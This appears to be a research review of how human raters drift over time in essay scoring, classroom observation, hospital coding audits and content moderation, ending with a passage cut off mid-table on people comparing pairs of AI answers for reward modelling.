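The declines for self-harm and thinking problems suggest that practice matters even over these long periods. Barwick and colleagues raise the possibility that practitioners met few children with those problems and so had little practice scoring them. They also warn that some of the changes over time may be due to chance, because they ran many statistical tests. If lack of practice does explain the declines, raters could lose calibration on rare cases while keeping it on common ones.

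Barwick and colleagues say their findings offer some support for certifying practitioners every three years instead of annually, but they chose every two years. That is a reasonable compromise given the cost of testing thousands of people, but it does not show that raters stay accurate for two years without calibration.

### What it would take to measure the interval

Evidence suggests that calibration lasts at least three working days for experienced essay raters who keep scoring. Watari's result suggests that some benefit can last a month in a different kind of work. Neither study found when calibration wears off, because the effect was still present at each study's last check.

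When to recalibrate also depends on how much error a programme will accept. If raters' accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week, a programme that tolerates a one-point loss should recalibrate after two weeks, while one that tolerates a five-point loss can wait ten weeks. Another programme's interval is therefore of little use unless that programme's tolerance is also known.

Calibration may last for a different length of time for a team than for its individual members. If one rater in ten falls from 85% to 60% accuracy and the rest do not change, the team's average drops by only 2.5 points. The team would look calibrated even though a tenth of its work had become unreliable.

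A better experiment would test all raters immediately after training, then randomly assign them to return after different intervals, such as three days, two weeks, one month and three months. Each rater should return only once, because a test with feedback is also a refresher. Some groups should keep working during the interval and others stop, to separate the effect of time from the effect of lost practice.

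A large programme could run such an experiment. Suppose raters average 80% accuracy, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and each rater scores 100 items with agreed answers. With 25 raters in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between two intervals. Testing four intervals would take 100 raters, or 200 if half kept working and half stopped.

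## How far do raters drift during months of scoring?

Classroom observers' severity can change a great deal within their first few days of work. Yet in a school testing programme shared by several American states, drift over three administrations changed students' final scores by less than one point, on tests that span more than 400 points. These findings are compatible because the first study measured changes in the raters' severity, while the second measured the effect of drift on students' scores.

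### Studies that found marked drift

*Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) studied ratings of 458 teachers over two years. Observers judged the quality of teaching using the Classroom Assessment Scoring System for secondary schools. The analysis combined generalizability theory with B-splines, smooth curves that can be steep in one stretch and flat in the next. A straight line would have spread a sudden early change over the whole two years.

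Drift was very large in the observers' first days and persisted afterwards. The observers also did not converge on a common level of severity, even over two years of applying the same protocol.

Early drift can be unfair to the people who are scored first. Suppose an observer scores teachers half a point too low in the first week and then keeps to the agreed standard for the rest of the year. The observer's average severity for the year will be almost normal, so a correction based on that average would barely change the first week's scores. Those teachers would still score nearly half a point lower than equally good teachers whom the same observer saw in May.

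A rater's severity can also change from day to day. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews a study in which Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 trained raters who scored the writing of 8,285 elementary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted a separate many-facet Rasch model to each day's scores to estimate each rater's severity that day. Severity differed significantly between raters and between days for the same rater. Congdon and McQueen concluded that programmes should estimate severity again on each scoring occasion.

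Models fitted separately to each day's scores usually set the raters' average severity to zero, so they cannot detect drift that all the raters share. With thousands of scores, even a small change can be statistically significant.

Park reviews several other studies with similar results. Lunz and Stahl (1990) found unstable severity in two of three grading periods for essays and oral exams. Myford (1991) found significant changes over a month in ratings of dramatic performances, regardless of the raters' expertise. McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed a clinical skills exam for three months and adjusted for two measures of the candidates' ability, so that they would not mistake a weaker group of candidates for a stricter examiner. The examiners they studied had seemed stable, but some drifted significantly, so an examiner who holds steady for weeks may still drift over several months.

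*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (Lamprianou et al., 2020) covers the longest of these records, from 2002 to 2014. It used one measure of severity and two of consistency to study raters of the writing paper in a national English exam. Individual raters were not stable, so their behaviour was difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one administration to the next.

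The community of raters developed more stable characteristics when the same people returned each year. Years with low retention and many newcomers, which the researchers call "cultural shocks", unsettled the group and made past data less useful.

Newcomers may change how the other raters score, but turnover can also look like drift when no rater's scoring has changed. Suppose a rater always scores 0.3 points below the agreed standard, in a group that averages 0.1 points below it. The rater looks 0.2 points stricter than average. The next year, stricter newcomers bring the group's average to 0.4 points below the standard. The same rater now looks 0.1 points more lenient than average, despite scoring exactly as before. Any study that measures severity only relative to the current group has this problem.

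### When feedback only seems to work

Raters can drift even when they receive feedback on their own severity. In a study by Wilson and Case (2000), which Park also reviews, raters received feedback based on severity estimates for each half-day. They still drifted significantly between periods, and the feedback helped some of them more than others.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001) extended this by giving the raters' leaders real-time feedback based on estimates from five successive periods. Raters moved closer to the average, but a controlled test showed that the feedback had not worked.

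Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Suppose the raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and the estimate for any one period has an error with the same standard deviation. Among raters who appear 0.6 logits stricter than average, about half of that gap is estimation error, so their true severity averages about 0.3 logits above the mean. Their estimates in the next period will average about 0.3 too, so they will seem to have moved halfway back to the group even if nobody spoke to them. A supervisor who did speak to them would probably conclude that the feedback had worked.

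The same error can make stable raters appear to drift, so a plot of severity by period needs margins of error, and a test of feedback needs a comparison group that receives none.

### Studies that found little

*Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) examined three consecutive administrations of the multi-state school test, from 2016 to 2018. It measured severity with seeded items, so it could detect drift that raters shared.

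Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable, while raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English. On essays, they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others. The net effect of these shifts on students' scaled scores, which the programme reports, was less than one point.

One scaled-score point is about 0.2% of the range of these tests. Drift has little effect on total scores partly because a student who loses a little on one trait can gain a little on another. A school that used the trait scores separately, for instance to decide which part of writing to teach, would not benefit from this cancellation.

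A small average shift can also matter at a pass mark. If a million students take a test and their scores spread over 500 points, an average of 2,000 students get each score, and more get the scores near the middle. Moving everyone by one point could then change whether a few thousand students pass. Palermo and colleagues work for Measurement Incorporated, which sells test scoring. This is no reason to dismiss their study, but independent confirmation would be useful.

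Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied rater accuracy within a single season. The data covered 1,329 raters who scored short writing and research answers from the spring 2017 English tests in 11 American states and territories. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points. One answer in 20 was seeded, and the raters gave the seeded answers 644,670 scores in total, or about 485 per rater.

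On their first day, raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.163 points, and this difference barely changed afterwards. The estimated daily change and both ends of its 95% interval round to zero at three decimal places, so 30 days of scoring would change the average difference by less than 0.015 points.

Individual raters were less steady. Palermo's model fitted the data much better when each rater had a separate trend, and some raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Palermo measured accuracy as the distance between the rater's score and the expert's, regardless of which was higher. A rater who scored a tenth of the items one point too high in April and a tenth one point too low in May would show no change on this measure, even though their average score relative to the expert's had fallen by 0.2 points.

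Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in scoring accuracy, and stable differences between raters for about 3%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Some of a rater's apparent good and bad days may therefore come from the mix of answers they scored on those days.

According to Palermo's summary, Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011) reached similar conclusions about English essays. Novice raters, experienced raters and team leaders had similar overall accuracy, and their accuracy changed over time in similar ways. Each rater's own accuracy varied significantly. Leckie and Baird suggested that particular raters may find particular essays hard to score. If so, training raters better on the kinds of essay they find hard might help more than reminding them again of the general standard.

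### How long a severity estimate stays useful

Programmes that correct scores for a rater's severity need to know how long an estimate of that severity remains valid. In Park's account of the licensing-exam study by Harik and colleagues, corrections made scores more precise when the programme used the estimates within one or two months. Corrections based on estimates five or six months old no longer helped and could do harm.

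A little algebra explains how a correction can become harmful. Let σ² be the variance of the raters' severities, and let ρ be the correlation between a rater's severity at the time of the estimate and the same rater's severity now. If the programme does nothing, differences in severity add σ² to the error variance of the scores. If it subtracts an old estimate that was perfectly accurate at the time, and the spread of severities has stayed the same, the error variance that remains is:

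2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is larger than σ² whenever ρ is below 0.5. Real estimates also contain error, which the correction adds to every score. The last column of the table uses an assumed error variance of σ²/5.

| Correlation between old and current severity | Error left after correcting with a perfect estimate | Error left after correcting with a realistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 40% |
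| 0.7 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 120% |
| 0.3 | 140% | 160% |

The percentages are relative to the error variance without correction. With the realistic estimate, correcting increases the error variance once the correlation falls below 0.6. If the correlation is 0.4, a rater who was strict in January will probably still be somewhat strict in June. But on average only 40% of the January severity remains, and the programme subtracts the full January amount.

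The timing in Harik's results also gives a clue about how raters drift. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished between raters who gradually depart from shared criteria within a scoring session and raters who apply the criteria differently from one session to the next. Three simple patterns show how the effects of these two kinds of drift differ over several months. In each pattern, a rater's severity changes by about a tenth of a point a month.

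| How severity changes | Typical gap after one month | Typical gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| It varies at random around a fixed level | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| It takes a random step up or down each month | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| It moves steadily in one direction | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Harik and colleagues found that estimates of rater severity became less useful between the second month and the fifth, which suggests that changes in severity accumulate. If severity only varied around a fixed level, an estimate would be as useful after six months as after one. McKinley and Boulet similarly found that examiners who look stable over weeks can drift over months.

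Harik and colleagues also hypothesize that the speed of the loss depends on the scale. This seems plausible, because an examiner who records whether a candidate asked about allergies has much less room to change than one who rates how well the candidate listened. If so, a programme would need to measure how long its estimates stay usable for each scale separately, since a figure from one could be wrong for another.

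### Becoming stricter and becoming less discerning

A rater can also become less able to tell good work from bad, which Park calls a change in discrimination. Park models scoring as a perception followed by a decision. The rater forms an impression of an essay's quality, then compares it with personal cut points that separate a 1 from a 2, a 2 from a 3, and so on. Raising the cut points makes the rater stricter. Discrimination is how far apart neighbouring levels of quality appear to the rater, relative to the random error in each impression.

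The next table applies this model to one rater and an essay from the middle of a six-point scale. In the first row, neighbouring levels are four units apart and the cut points lie halfway between them.

| Rater | Correct score | Score too low | Score too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels four units apart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Same rater, with cut points raised by one unit | 68% | 27% | 5% | −0.23 points |
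| Levels two units apart | 46% | 27% | 27% | 0 |

The rater who has become stricter makes a few more errors, mostly in the same direction, so a supervisor who watched only the average score would notice the change. That supervisor would miss the less discerning rater's many additional errors because they balance out.

Park simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays, two raters per essay, and repeated each simulation 100 times. After each round of scoring, a statistical model estimated each essay's level from the pairs of scores. It initially placed 84.3% of the essays correctly. This fell to 82.3% when six raters became more lenient by one unit, to 82.5% when the same six became stricter, and to 82.0% when nine raters shifted, some becoming more lenient and others stricter.

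Changes in discrimination had a much larger effect. Raising average discrimination from two units to four increased correct classification from 61.9% to 84.3%, so a fall from four to two would lower it by about 22 percentage points.

The two changes differed in size, however. Moving the cut points by one unit is a shift of a quarter of the distance between levels for a typical rater in the simulation, whereas doubling discrimination is a drastic improvement. A bigger shift in severity might have done more damage.

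Park also refitted the model after the raters had changed, so it could estimate each rater's new cut points and adjust for them. This kept most of the change in severity from affecting the classification. Raw scores have no such adjustment, so in a programme that reports them, the stricter rater in the table would lower a middling essay's score by almost a quarter of a point. No model can fully recover differences between essays that a less discerning rater missed, so the result suggests monitoring raters' discernment as well as their severity.

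The thesis also analyses two real tests. On a teacher certification exam, Park followed 32 raters over seven administrations. Some became stricter and others more lenient, but there was no meaningful overall trend, and the model's expected accuracy stayed at about 75%. On a high-school writing test, 18 raters worked for up to a year. The average cut points shifted by statistically significant but tiny amounts. At the fastest rate, a cut point would move about 13% of the distance between neighbouring scores over the year.

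Park included only raters who had scored in at least six administrations or months, which excluded 13 of the 45 certification raters and 10 of the 28 writing raters. If raters who drifted badly were more likely to leave, or if newcomers drift most, the results understate how much the full teams drifted.

The writing test also shows how much a conclusion about drift can depend on the statistical model. In Park's model, average discrimination rose from 5.8 in January to 8.9 in December, so the raters seemed to have become much more discerning. The same scores showed no trend under two other common models. Park's simulations suggest this is partly because those models underestimate discrimination when most essays earn scores in the middle of the scale, as they did on this test.

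The rise was also abrupt, from an average discrimination of 6.4 in August to 9.5 in September. Learning from practice would probably produce a smoother rise, so something else may have changed in September, such as the essay questions or the mix of students.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether drift is measured in each rater's severity or in students' final scores. Suppose half the raters become 0.3 points stricter over three months and the other half become 0.3 points more lenient. A study of individual severity would find that every rater had drifted, while a study of the average across raters would find no change. If ten raters, chosen at random, each score one of a student's ten answers, their drift would typically shift the student's average score by about 0.1 points.

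If all the raters become 0.3 points stricter, their errors no longer cancel out, but the rest of the test can still dilute the change. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a state writing test for fourth-grade students with 32 selected-response questions (such as multiple choice) and one essay worth up to five points. If the programme simply added the points, a loss of 0.3 on the essay would be less than 1% of the maximum total score.

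The essay can have more influence if the programme also uses it to link one year's test to the next. Programmes link tests by repeating some questions and treating any change in the scores on them as a change in the students. If the essay is one of those questions, rater drift can distort the results for the whole test. The state study therefore rescored the first year's papers before linking the two years.

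Drift may depend more on how new raters are to the particular work than on their overall experience. Casabianca and colleagues found the largest drift in the observers' first days. Palermo found no difference in accuracy between new and senior raters, Leckie and Baird's novices changed in much the same way as their team leaders, and Myford's experts drifted too. A person who has scored essays for ten years is still new to a rubric on the first day of using it. Park's long-serving raters were past that stage for most of the period the thesis covers.

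Palermo's analysis could have missed a short settling-in period because it fitted a straight line to each rater's accuracy. Suppose the average error is 0.19 points on each of the first two days and 0.16 on each of the next 28. A straight line fitted to all 30 days would fall by about 0.0004 points a day, which rounds to zero at three decimal places, even though the error dropped by a sixth after the second day. A labelling team with high turnover would have many people in those first days at any given time.

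Close monitoring probably reduces the drift that researchers can observe. In the programme that Palermo studied, two raters independently scored 15% of the answers, and supervisors reread a rater's work when this check or the seeded items showed signs of a problem. Palermo therefore measured the drift that remained after those corrections. The raters might have drifted much further without them, but none of these studies compared monitored raters with unmonitored ones. Hoskens and Wilson's failed test also shows that feedback does not always work.

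The number of points on the scale also affects the results. Suppose essays are spread evenly from the worst to the best, and a rater raises every cut point between scores by 2% of that range. A scale from 0 to 2 has two cut points, so about 4% of the scores change. A scale from 1 to 6 has five, so about 10% change. In both cases the average score falls by 2% of the scale's length. Counting exact matches would therefore show more than twice as much drift on the longer scale, while measuring the shift as a share of the scale would show no difference. A modest change in severity would be harder to see on Palermo's three-point scale than on the six-point scale of Park's certification exam.

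## What do medical coding and content moderation add?

Most studies of drift in essay scoring follow raters who use the same rubric throughout. Medical coders and content moderators work from much longer rule books, which their owners revise while the work goes on. A revision can make a previously correct code wrong, even if the coder reads records exactly as before.

Auditors can easily mistake this change of standard for drift, but a coder who has missed a revision needs to learn the new rule, while one who has drifted needs to return to a rule that hasn't changed.

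### From a patient's record to a set of codes

Coders in English hospitals read the record of a patient's stay, find the codes for the diagnoses and procedures in it, and put those codes in order. They record diagnoses in ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and procedures in OPCS-4, which only the UK uses.

Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Clinical Coding Policy and Procedure* (2025) sets out the national rule that the first code, the primary diagnosis, is the main condition that staff treated or investigated during the episode of care. If the clinician has not reached a definite diagnosis, the coder records the main symptom, abnormal finding or problem instead. The coder then records other relevant conditions as secondary diagnoses, including any coexisting condition that affects how staff manage the patient during that episode.

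Suppose a patient with diabetes comes in with pneumonia. Pneumonia is the primary diagnosis, and diabetes is a secondary one if, for example, nurses have to adjust the patient's insulin. Coders will rarely disagree about the pneumonia. They can more easily disagree about whether a mild, stable condition affected the patient's care, so drift seems more likely in secondary codes.

Hennessy, Quan and colleagues (2010), in *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, say that the quality of coded data depends mainly on how clearly and completely clinicians document a case and how accurately and consistently coders translate that record. An audit that measures only the final codes doesn't separate documentation problems from coding errors.

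### How an audit recodes a sample

Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology* describes how auditors check hospital coding in Wales. A national database generates a random list of episodes lasting ten days or less. Auditors take each patient's case notes, compare the hospital's codes with the national standards and classify every error by type. If an episode is missing from the notes, the auditors replace it with another.

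The auditors separate coder errors from non-coder errors, such as those caused by software that automatically reorders codes or by a local policy that contradicts national standards. Retraining coders would not fix either problem.

England makes the same distinction, but both kinds of error lower a hospital's accuracy score. NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023) sets these minimum percentages of correct codes:

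| | Acute trusts: standard met | Acute trusts: exceeded | Mental health trusts: standard met | Mental health trusts: exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Secondary diagnosis | 80% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Primary procedure | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Secondary procedure | 80% | 90% | 75% | 80% |

A trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services) must reach the required level in all four categories. Wales recommends the same 90% and 80% minimums as England sets for acute trusts. The lower targets for secondary codes make sense because those codes require more judgement.

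These percentages date from the 2023 guidance. In September 2025, NHS England's *Principle E4* told assessors to check a trust's coding policy, practice, audits and training, but it gives no accuracy percentages of its own.

The 2023 guidance requires acute trusts to audit at least 200 episodes a year, or 2% of episodes if that is fewer. This is enough for a rough estimate of a whole department's accuracy. A department that gets 88% of primary diagnoses right in the long run has more than a one-in-five chance of reaching the 90% target in a random sample of 200. One with a long-run accuracy of 92% has about a one-in-eight chance of missing it.

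The sample is far too small to follow individual coders. If ten people share the work equally, the audit covers about 20 episodes from each, as few as in the short tests that were poor at detecting a ten-point fall in one rater's accuracy. A trust that audits once a year also cannot tell whether errors built up gradually or began the week before.

Drift can also go unnoticed because of how errors are defined. In Wales, auditors report unnecessary codes but leave them out of the error percentage, partly because judging relevance requires discretion. A team could therefore drift towards recording too much without any change in its official accuracy. If a patient's record calls for ten secondary codes, a coder who gets eight right scores 80%, whether they add no irrelevant codes or four.

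Excluding episodes longer than ten days probably also makes the results look better. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* (Platis, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) reports a Greek audit in which 22% of all cases needed coding changes, compared with 43% of those in which the patient stayed more than one day. Longer stays tend to involve more conditions and procedures, so a coder has more to miss.

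Auditors need checking too. The Greek team had its own medical examiners recheck a subset of the audited cases, and they found that 26% needed coding changes. The main audit found 22%, but the two figures are directly comparable only if the two sets of cases were similar. Comparing the two verdicts on each rechecked case would have measured the auditors' accuracy better.

### When the rule book changes

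Medical coding standards in England change often enough to matter to anyone tracking coders over several years. For example, Shropshire Community Health NHS Trust's reference list includes a 2023 version of the procedure classification, standards for a 2026 version, and a 2025 edition of the diagnosis standards.

Under NHS England's audit rules, auditors use the current audit method but judge each code by the standards in force when the coder assigned it. If a rule changes in April, a code correctly assigned in March still counts as correct. Auditors therefore need the date of every code and access to earlier editions of the rules.

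Researchers who study disease trends need to compare years under one standard, so a code that was correct at the time can still cause problems. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reports that the frequency of some diagnoses changed suddenly when American hospitals switched to their version of ICD-10 in October 2015. In inpatient data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, diagnoses of cardiac arrhythmias fell by 8.9%, while diagnoses of psychoses rose by 10.9%.

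So many patients are unlikely to have changed in a single quarter. But the new definitions may not explain the whole jump, because coders could also have made mistakes while learning the new system. Kusnoor and colleagues note that researchers generally did not establish which was responsible.

Coding the same cases under both sets of rules separates a change in the rules from a change in the patients. One study in the review applied ICD-10 to American deaths from 1996, when the country still used the previous classification. Switching classifications left the top five causes of death unchanged, but diabetes and the category of influenza and pneumonia swapped sixth and seventh places, Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten, and chronic liver disease dropped out.

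Coders may also become more accurate for some time after adopting a new rule book. Januel, Luthi and colleagues (2011), in *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, examined records from three hospitals in Switzerland, which introduced ICD-10 in 1998. Two research nurses reviewed the charts of 3,499 patients discharged in 1999, 2001 or 2003 and recorded which of 36 conditions each patient had. The researchers then calculated how many of those conditions the hospitals had coded.

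| Share of conditions in the charts that hospitals had coded | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median across the 17 conditions in the Charlson index | 36.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Median across the 29 conditions in the Elixhauser index | 34.2% | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| High blood pressure | 49.6% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Cardiac arrhythmias | 35.3% | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| Rheumatic disease | 37.2% | 55.4% | 26.8% |

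The two indexes are overlapping standard lists of conditions that researchers use to measure how ill patients are. The share rose for 30 of the 36 conditions between 1999 and 2003, but only six increases were statistically significant. Rheumatic disease was the only condition with a significant fall.

Januel and colleagues suggest that coders improved as they learned the new system. That is plausible, but two of the three hospitals also introduced professional coders between 1999 and 2001. The improvement may have come from replacing the coders, without any individual becoming more accurate.

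The nurses' reviews were also an imperfect standard. Before the main review, both nurses read the same 50 charts, and their agreement ranged from worse than chance for one condition to perfect for another. They then received more training, and a single nurse reviewed each chart. The researchers could not find 979 charts. Losses were worst at the smallest hospital, which supplied only 195 of its intended 500 records for 2003.

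Even so, the Swiss data illustrate a risk in choosing a baseline. If a programme measures accuracy just after revising its rules, accuracy may later rise simply because people get used to the new rules. Comparing later results with that early low point could hide drift on the rules that did not change.

The opposite pattern appeared in Calgary, Canada, where 59 coders processed 422,618 hospital records over five years. Hennessy and colleagues found that the average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 in the first year to 3.9 in the last, while the annual number of records rose by 48%. These figures imply that the annual number of diagnoses rose by only about 11%.

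This could be shared drift towards recording less, perhaps because coders had less time for each record. It could also reflect a change in the coding rules or an increase in patients with simple conditions. The count alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing groups of coders would not have helped either, since those who coded the most records averaged 4.2 diagnoses per record over the five years and those who coded fewer averaged 4.3. Hennessy and colleagues did compare 1,292 records with nurses' chart reviews, but used the results to compare groups of coders, not years.

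### Refresher courses and what they are for

Health services require coders to take regular refresher courses. According to NHS England's *Annex* on coder training, last edited in October 2025, new coders must start a standards course within six months of taking the job. The course lasts at least 21 days for acute trusts and three for mental health trusts. Coders then take a refresher course every three years, but that interval isn't necessarily an estimate of how long calibration lasts.

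But in Wales, which also uses a three-year interval, Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical coding training programme* states that refreshers are designed to cover recent changes to coding standards. A refresher every three years can bring a coder up to date without showing that the coder stayed accurate in between. Some employers train coders more often, such as Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024), which requires annual training as well as a refresher every two to three years.

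An Iranian workshop shows that experienced staff may have a lot to learn about new rules. Paydar and Asadi (2021), in *Evaluating the effect of an in-service training workshop on ICD-10 coding instructions*, tested 45 hospital coders on the ICD-10 chapter about pregnancy and childbirth. Their average score on a ten-question test rose from 3.53 before the workshop to 8.40 afterwards. Their scores also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 2.1 to 1.2.

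The workshop covered new instructions and changes to the chapter that some of these coders may never have learned, so their low starting score doesn't show that they had drifted. Paydar and Asadi measured satisfaction and learning but not behaviour at work, and the higher final score doesn't tell us whether the coders coded real records more accurately. They report no comparison group and no later test, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from taking the test twice, or how long it lasted.

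### A year of feedback in one clinic

In *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics*, Gill, Menjivar and colleagues (2023) audited the billing codes that clinicians chose for their own patients' visits at University of Utah ear, nose and throat clinics. Longer or more complex visits get higher codes.

The rules for choosing a code changed in 2021. Under the new ones, clinicians could base the code on the complexity of their medical decisions or on the total time they spent on the visit that day. The university's billing department gave a lecture on the new rules in January, then sent clinicians feedback by email in March and June. It also audited 176 visits by five clinicians:

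| Period | Latest feedback | Visits audited | Codes that auditors changed | Billable work lost through wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Lecture | 53 | 60% | 35% |
| April to June | First email | 43 | 47% | 21% |
| July to December | Second email | 80 | 30% | 10% |

The fall from 60% to 30% is large, and the feedback may well have caused some of it. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice with the new rules. The clinicians did become more familiar with those rules. They used both complexity and time for 5 of the 53 visits in the first period and 32 of the 80 in the last.

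The first audit period began when the rules changed, and no audit measured the same clinicians' accuracy under the old rules, so the 60% figure is not evidence of drift. Some clinicians may have coded well for years and then struggled with the new rules.

The last period is also too long to show whether the benefit faded. Accuracy was 70% across the six months after the final email, and that single figure would hide any decline within those months. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether clinicians would need continued feedback to stay accurate.

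Medical coding therefore offers little evidence on how long calibration lasts. Neither the workshop nor the clinic study estimates it, and Kusnoor and colleagues found few articles on the longer-term effects of the US switch to ICD-10. Official targets and refresher intervals are administrative rules, so they don't provide an estimate either.

### Does payment push errors in one direction?

A hospital is usually paid more for a complex case than for a simple one, so a missing or extra diagnosis can lower or raise its payment. This incentive can push coding errors in one direction even if nobody intends to cheat.

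Suppose a hospital codes 1,000 records, 100 of them too low and 100 too high. It then rechecks only the records for which payment seems too low, and corrects 60 of the codes that were too low. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but the remaining errors favour the hospital, with 100 codes too high and only 40 too low. Although each correction was right, the hospital introduced bias by choosing which records to recheck based on payment.

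In the Utah clinics, however, 75 of the 76 codes that auditors changed had been too low. Gill and colleagues note that many clinicians may see low billing as a way to avoid accusations of fraud. A clinician who loses little by choosing a low code but fears an investigation over a high one has a reason to err low, even though the clinic loses income.

The university's own billing department decided which codes were wrong, and the university stood to gain from higher codes. Its corrections may still be right, but an independent audit would have been more convincing.

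The Greek audit also found more undercharging than overcharging. It covered 133,922 cases from the first year of a new payment system on Crete, which sorts patients by diagnosis and treatment into groups, each with its own price. Auditors moved 6.7% of the cases to a different group, usually a more expensive one. For patients who stayed more than a day, the main problems were missing secondary diagnoses, missing procedures and codes that were too general.

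Omissions like these can make errors one-sided without any financial motive. A tired coder is more likely to overlook a condition in a long record than to invent one. In 2003, for example, the Swiss hospitals coded high blood pressure for only 77% of the patients whose charts mentioned it, but the charts confirmed 95% of the cases they did code.

The Audit Commission, which checked hospital payments in England at the time, found both overcharges and undercharges. It reported average rates of errors affecting price of 8.0%, 16.4% and 9.8% for three groups of data in 2012–13. The average net financial errors were much smaller because overcharges and undercharges largely cancelled out. Hospitals undercharged by a net 0.3% and 2.9% in two of the groups and overcharged by a net 1.4% in the third.

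Some hospitals can consistently overcharge even when the average error is small. The Health Service Journal's *Clinical coding improves but third of trusts still overcharging* reported that a third of hospital trusts were overcharging the bodies that pay them, by as much as 6%. The report doesn't show whether payment incentives caused this, and coding had improved, according to its headline.

Auditors need to record the direction of each error as well as the number of errors, because accuracy alone would not reveal a bias caused by fear, haste or money.

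### Applying these lessons to content moderation

Like medical coders, content moderators apply detailed rules that their employers can revise. If a platform changes its definition of hate speech, a post that moderators rightly left up last month may now break the rules. The lessons from coding are therefore relevant to moderation, but coding audits cannot show how accurate moderators are or how long their training lasts. The figures below are invented to illustrate the measurements.

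Suppose a moderator judges 100 seeded posts, each of which the agreed answer marks as either allowed or forbidden. Before a revision, the moderator gets 90% right. The revision reverses the agreed answer for 12 of the posts and leaves the other 88 unchanged. Three things might happen next:

| After the revision | Accuracy on the 88 unchanged posts | Accuracy on the 12 changed posts | Overall accuracy |
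|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the new rule and does not drift | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Misses the new rule and does not drift | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Learns the new rule but drifts | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Overall accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but looking separately at posts that the revision did not affect distinguishes the two problems. With only 12 changed posts, one moderator's result would be imprecise, but a whole team's results could show whether people had understood the revision.

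A platform's definition of accuracy matters just as much. For example, a moderator might review 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. At first, the moderator removes 120 of the posts that break the rules and 30 that don't. Later, after becoming more lenient, the moderator removes only 80 of the 200 and wrongly removes 20 others. Each time, appeals reverse half of the wrongful removals.

| Definition of accuracy | At first | After becoming more lenient |
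|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions as a share of all posts | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Correct removals as a share of all removals | 80% | 80% |
| Removals that stand after appeals | 90% | 90% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 60% | 40% |

The moderator now misses far more forbidden posts, but only the last measure shows this clearly. The first barely changes because most posts are harmless and easy to judge. The second and third cover only posts the moderator removed. To estimate the last measure, a platform must also check a sample of posts that moderators left up, just as a coding auditor must read the notes to find a diagnosis the coder missed.

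A platform can also ask moderators to label the same posts twice. But random wavering alone can make the two sets of labels disagree often, as with the people who rejudged pairs of AI answers. If a moderator has an 80% chance of calling each borderline post hateful, and makes each decision independently, the two rounds will match only 68% of the time.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If the moderator has a steady 80% chance of labelling each post hateful, 16% of the posts go from hateful to acceptable and another 16% go the other way. If the chance falls to 60% before the second round, 32% go from hateful to acceptable and only 12% go the other way. This imbalance suggests that the moderator has become more lenient, if the rules stayed the same between rounds. If the definition of hate speech changed, some labels may have changed because the moderator applied the new definition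 correctly.

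## What changes when raters compare two AI answers?

When a rater scores a single essay, the score depends partly on how strict the rater is. Comparing two AI answers removes that influence. Suppose a rater forms an impression of each answer from its accuracy and its concision:

impression = (weight on accuracy × accuracy) + (weight on concision × concision) − severity

The choice depends on d, the impression of answer A minus the impression of answer B. Severity lowers both impressions by the same amount, so it cancels. The Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling, turns the difference into the probability that the rater picks A:

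P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A rater who becomes much harsher over time will still pick the same answer from each pair, so a labelling team can largely ignore overall severity, which essay-scoring programmes monitor closely.

A rater's strictness cancels out only if it applies equally to both answers. A rater who becomes stricter only about factual errors is giving accuracy more weight, and that change does not cancel out.

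### What survives the comparison

Suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, and B is one unit more concise. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and concision a weight of 0.5 has a d of 0.5 and picks A 62% of the time. Some months later, the rater's weights have moved to 0.7 for accuracy and 0.8 for concision. Now d is −0.1, and the rater picks A only 47.5% of the time. The rater now picks B more often, although the answers are the same and the rater is working just as carefully.

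Raters can also become less consistent, perhaps because they are tired or in a hurry. In the model, this shrinks all the weights together, so chance plays a larger part in each choice. The table compares the two kinds of change on different pairs of answers.

| How often the rater picks A | Weights 1.0 and 0.5 | Changed weights (0.7 and 0.8) | Less consistent (0.5 and 0.25) |
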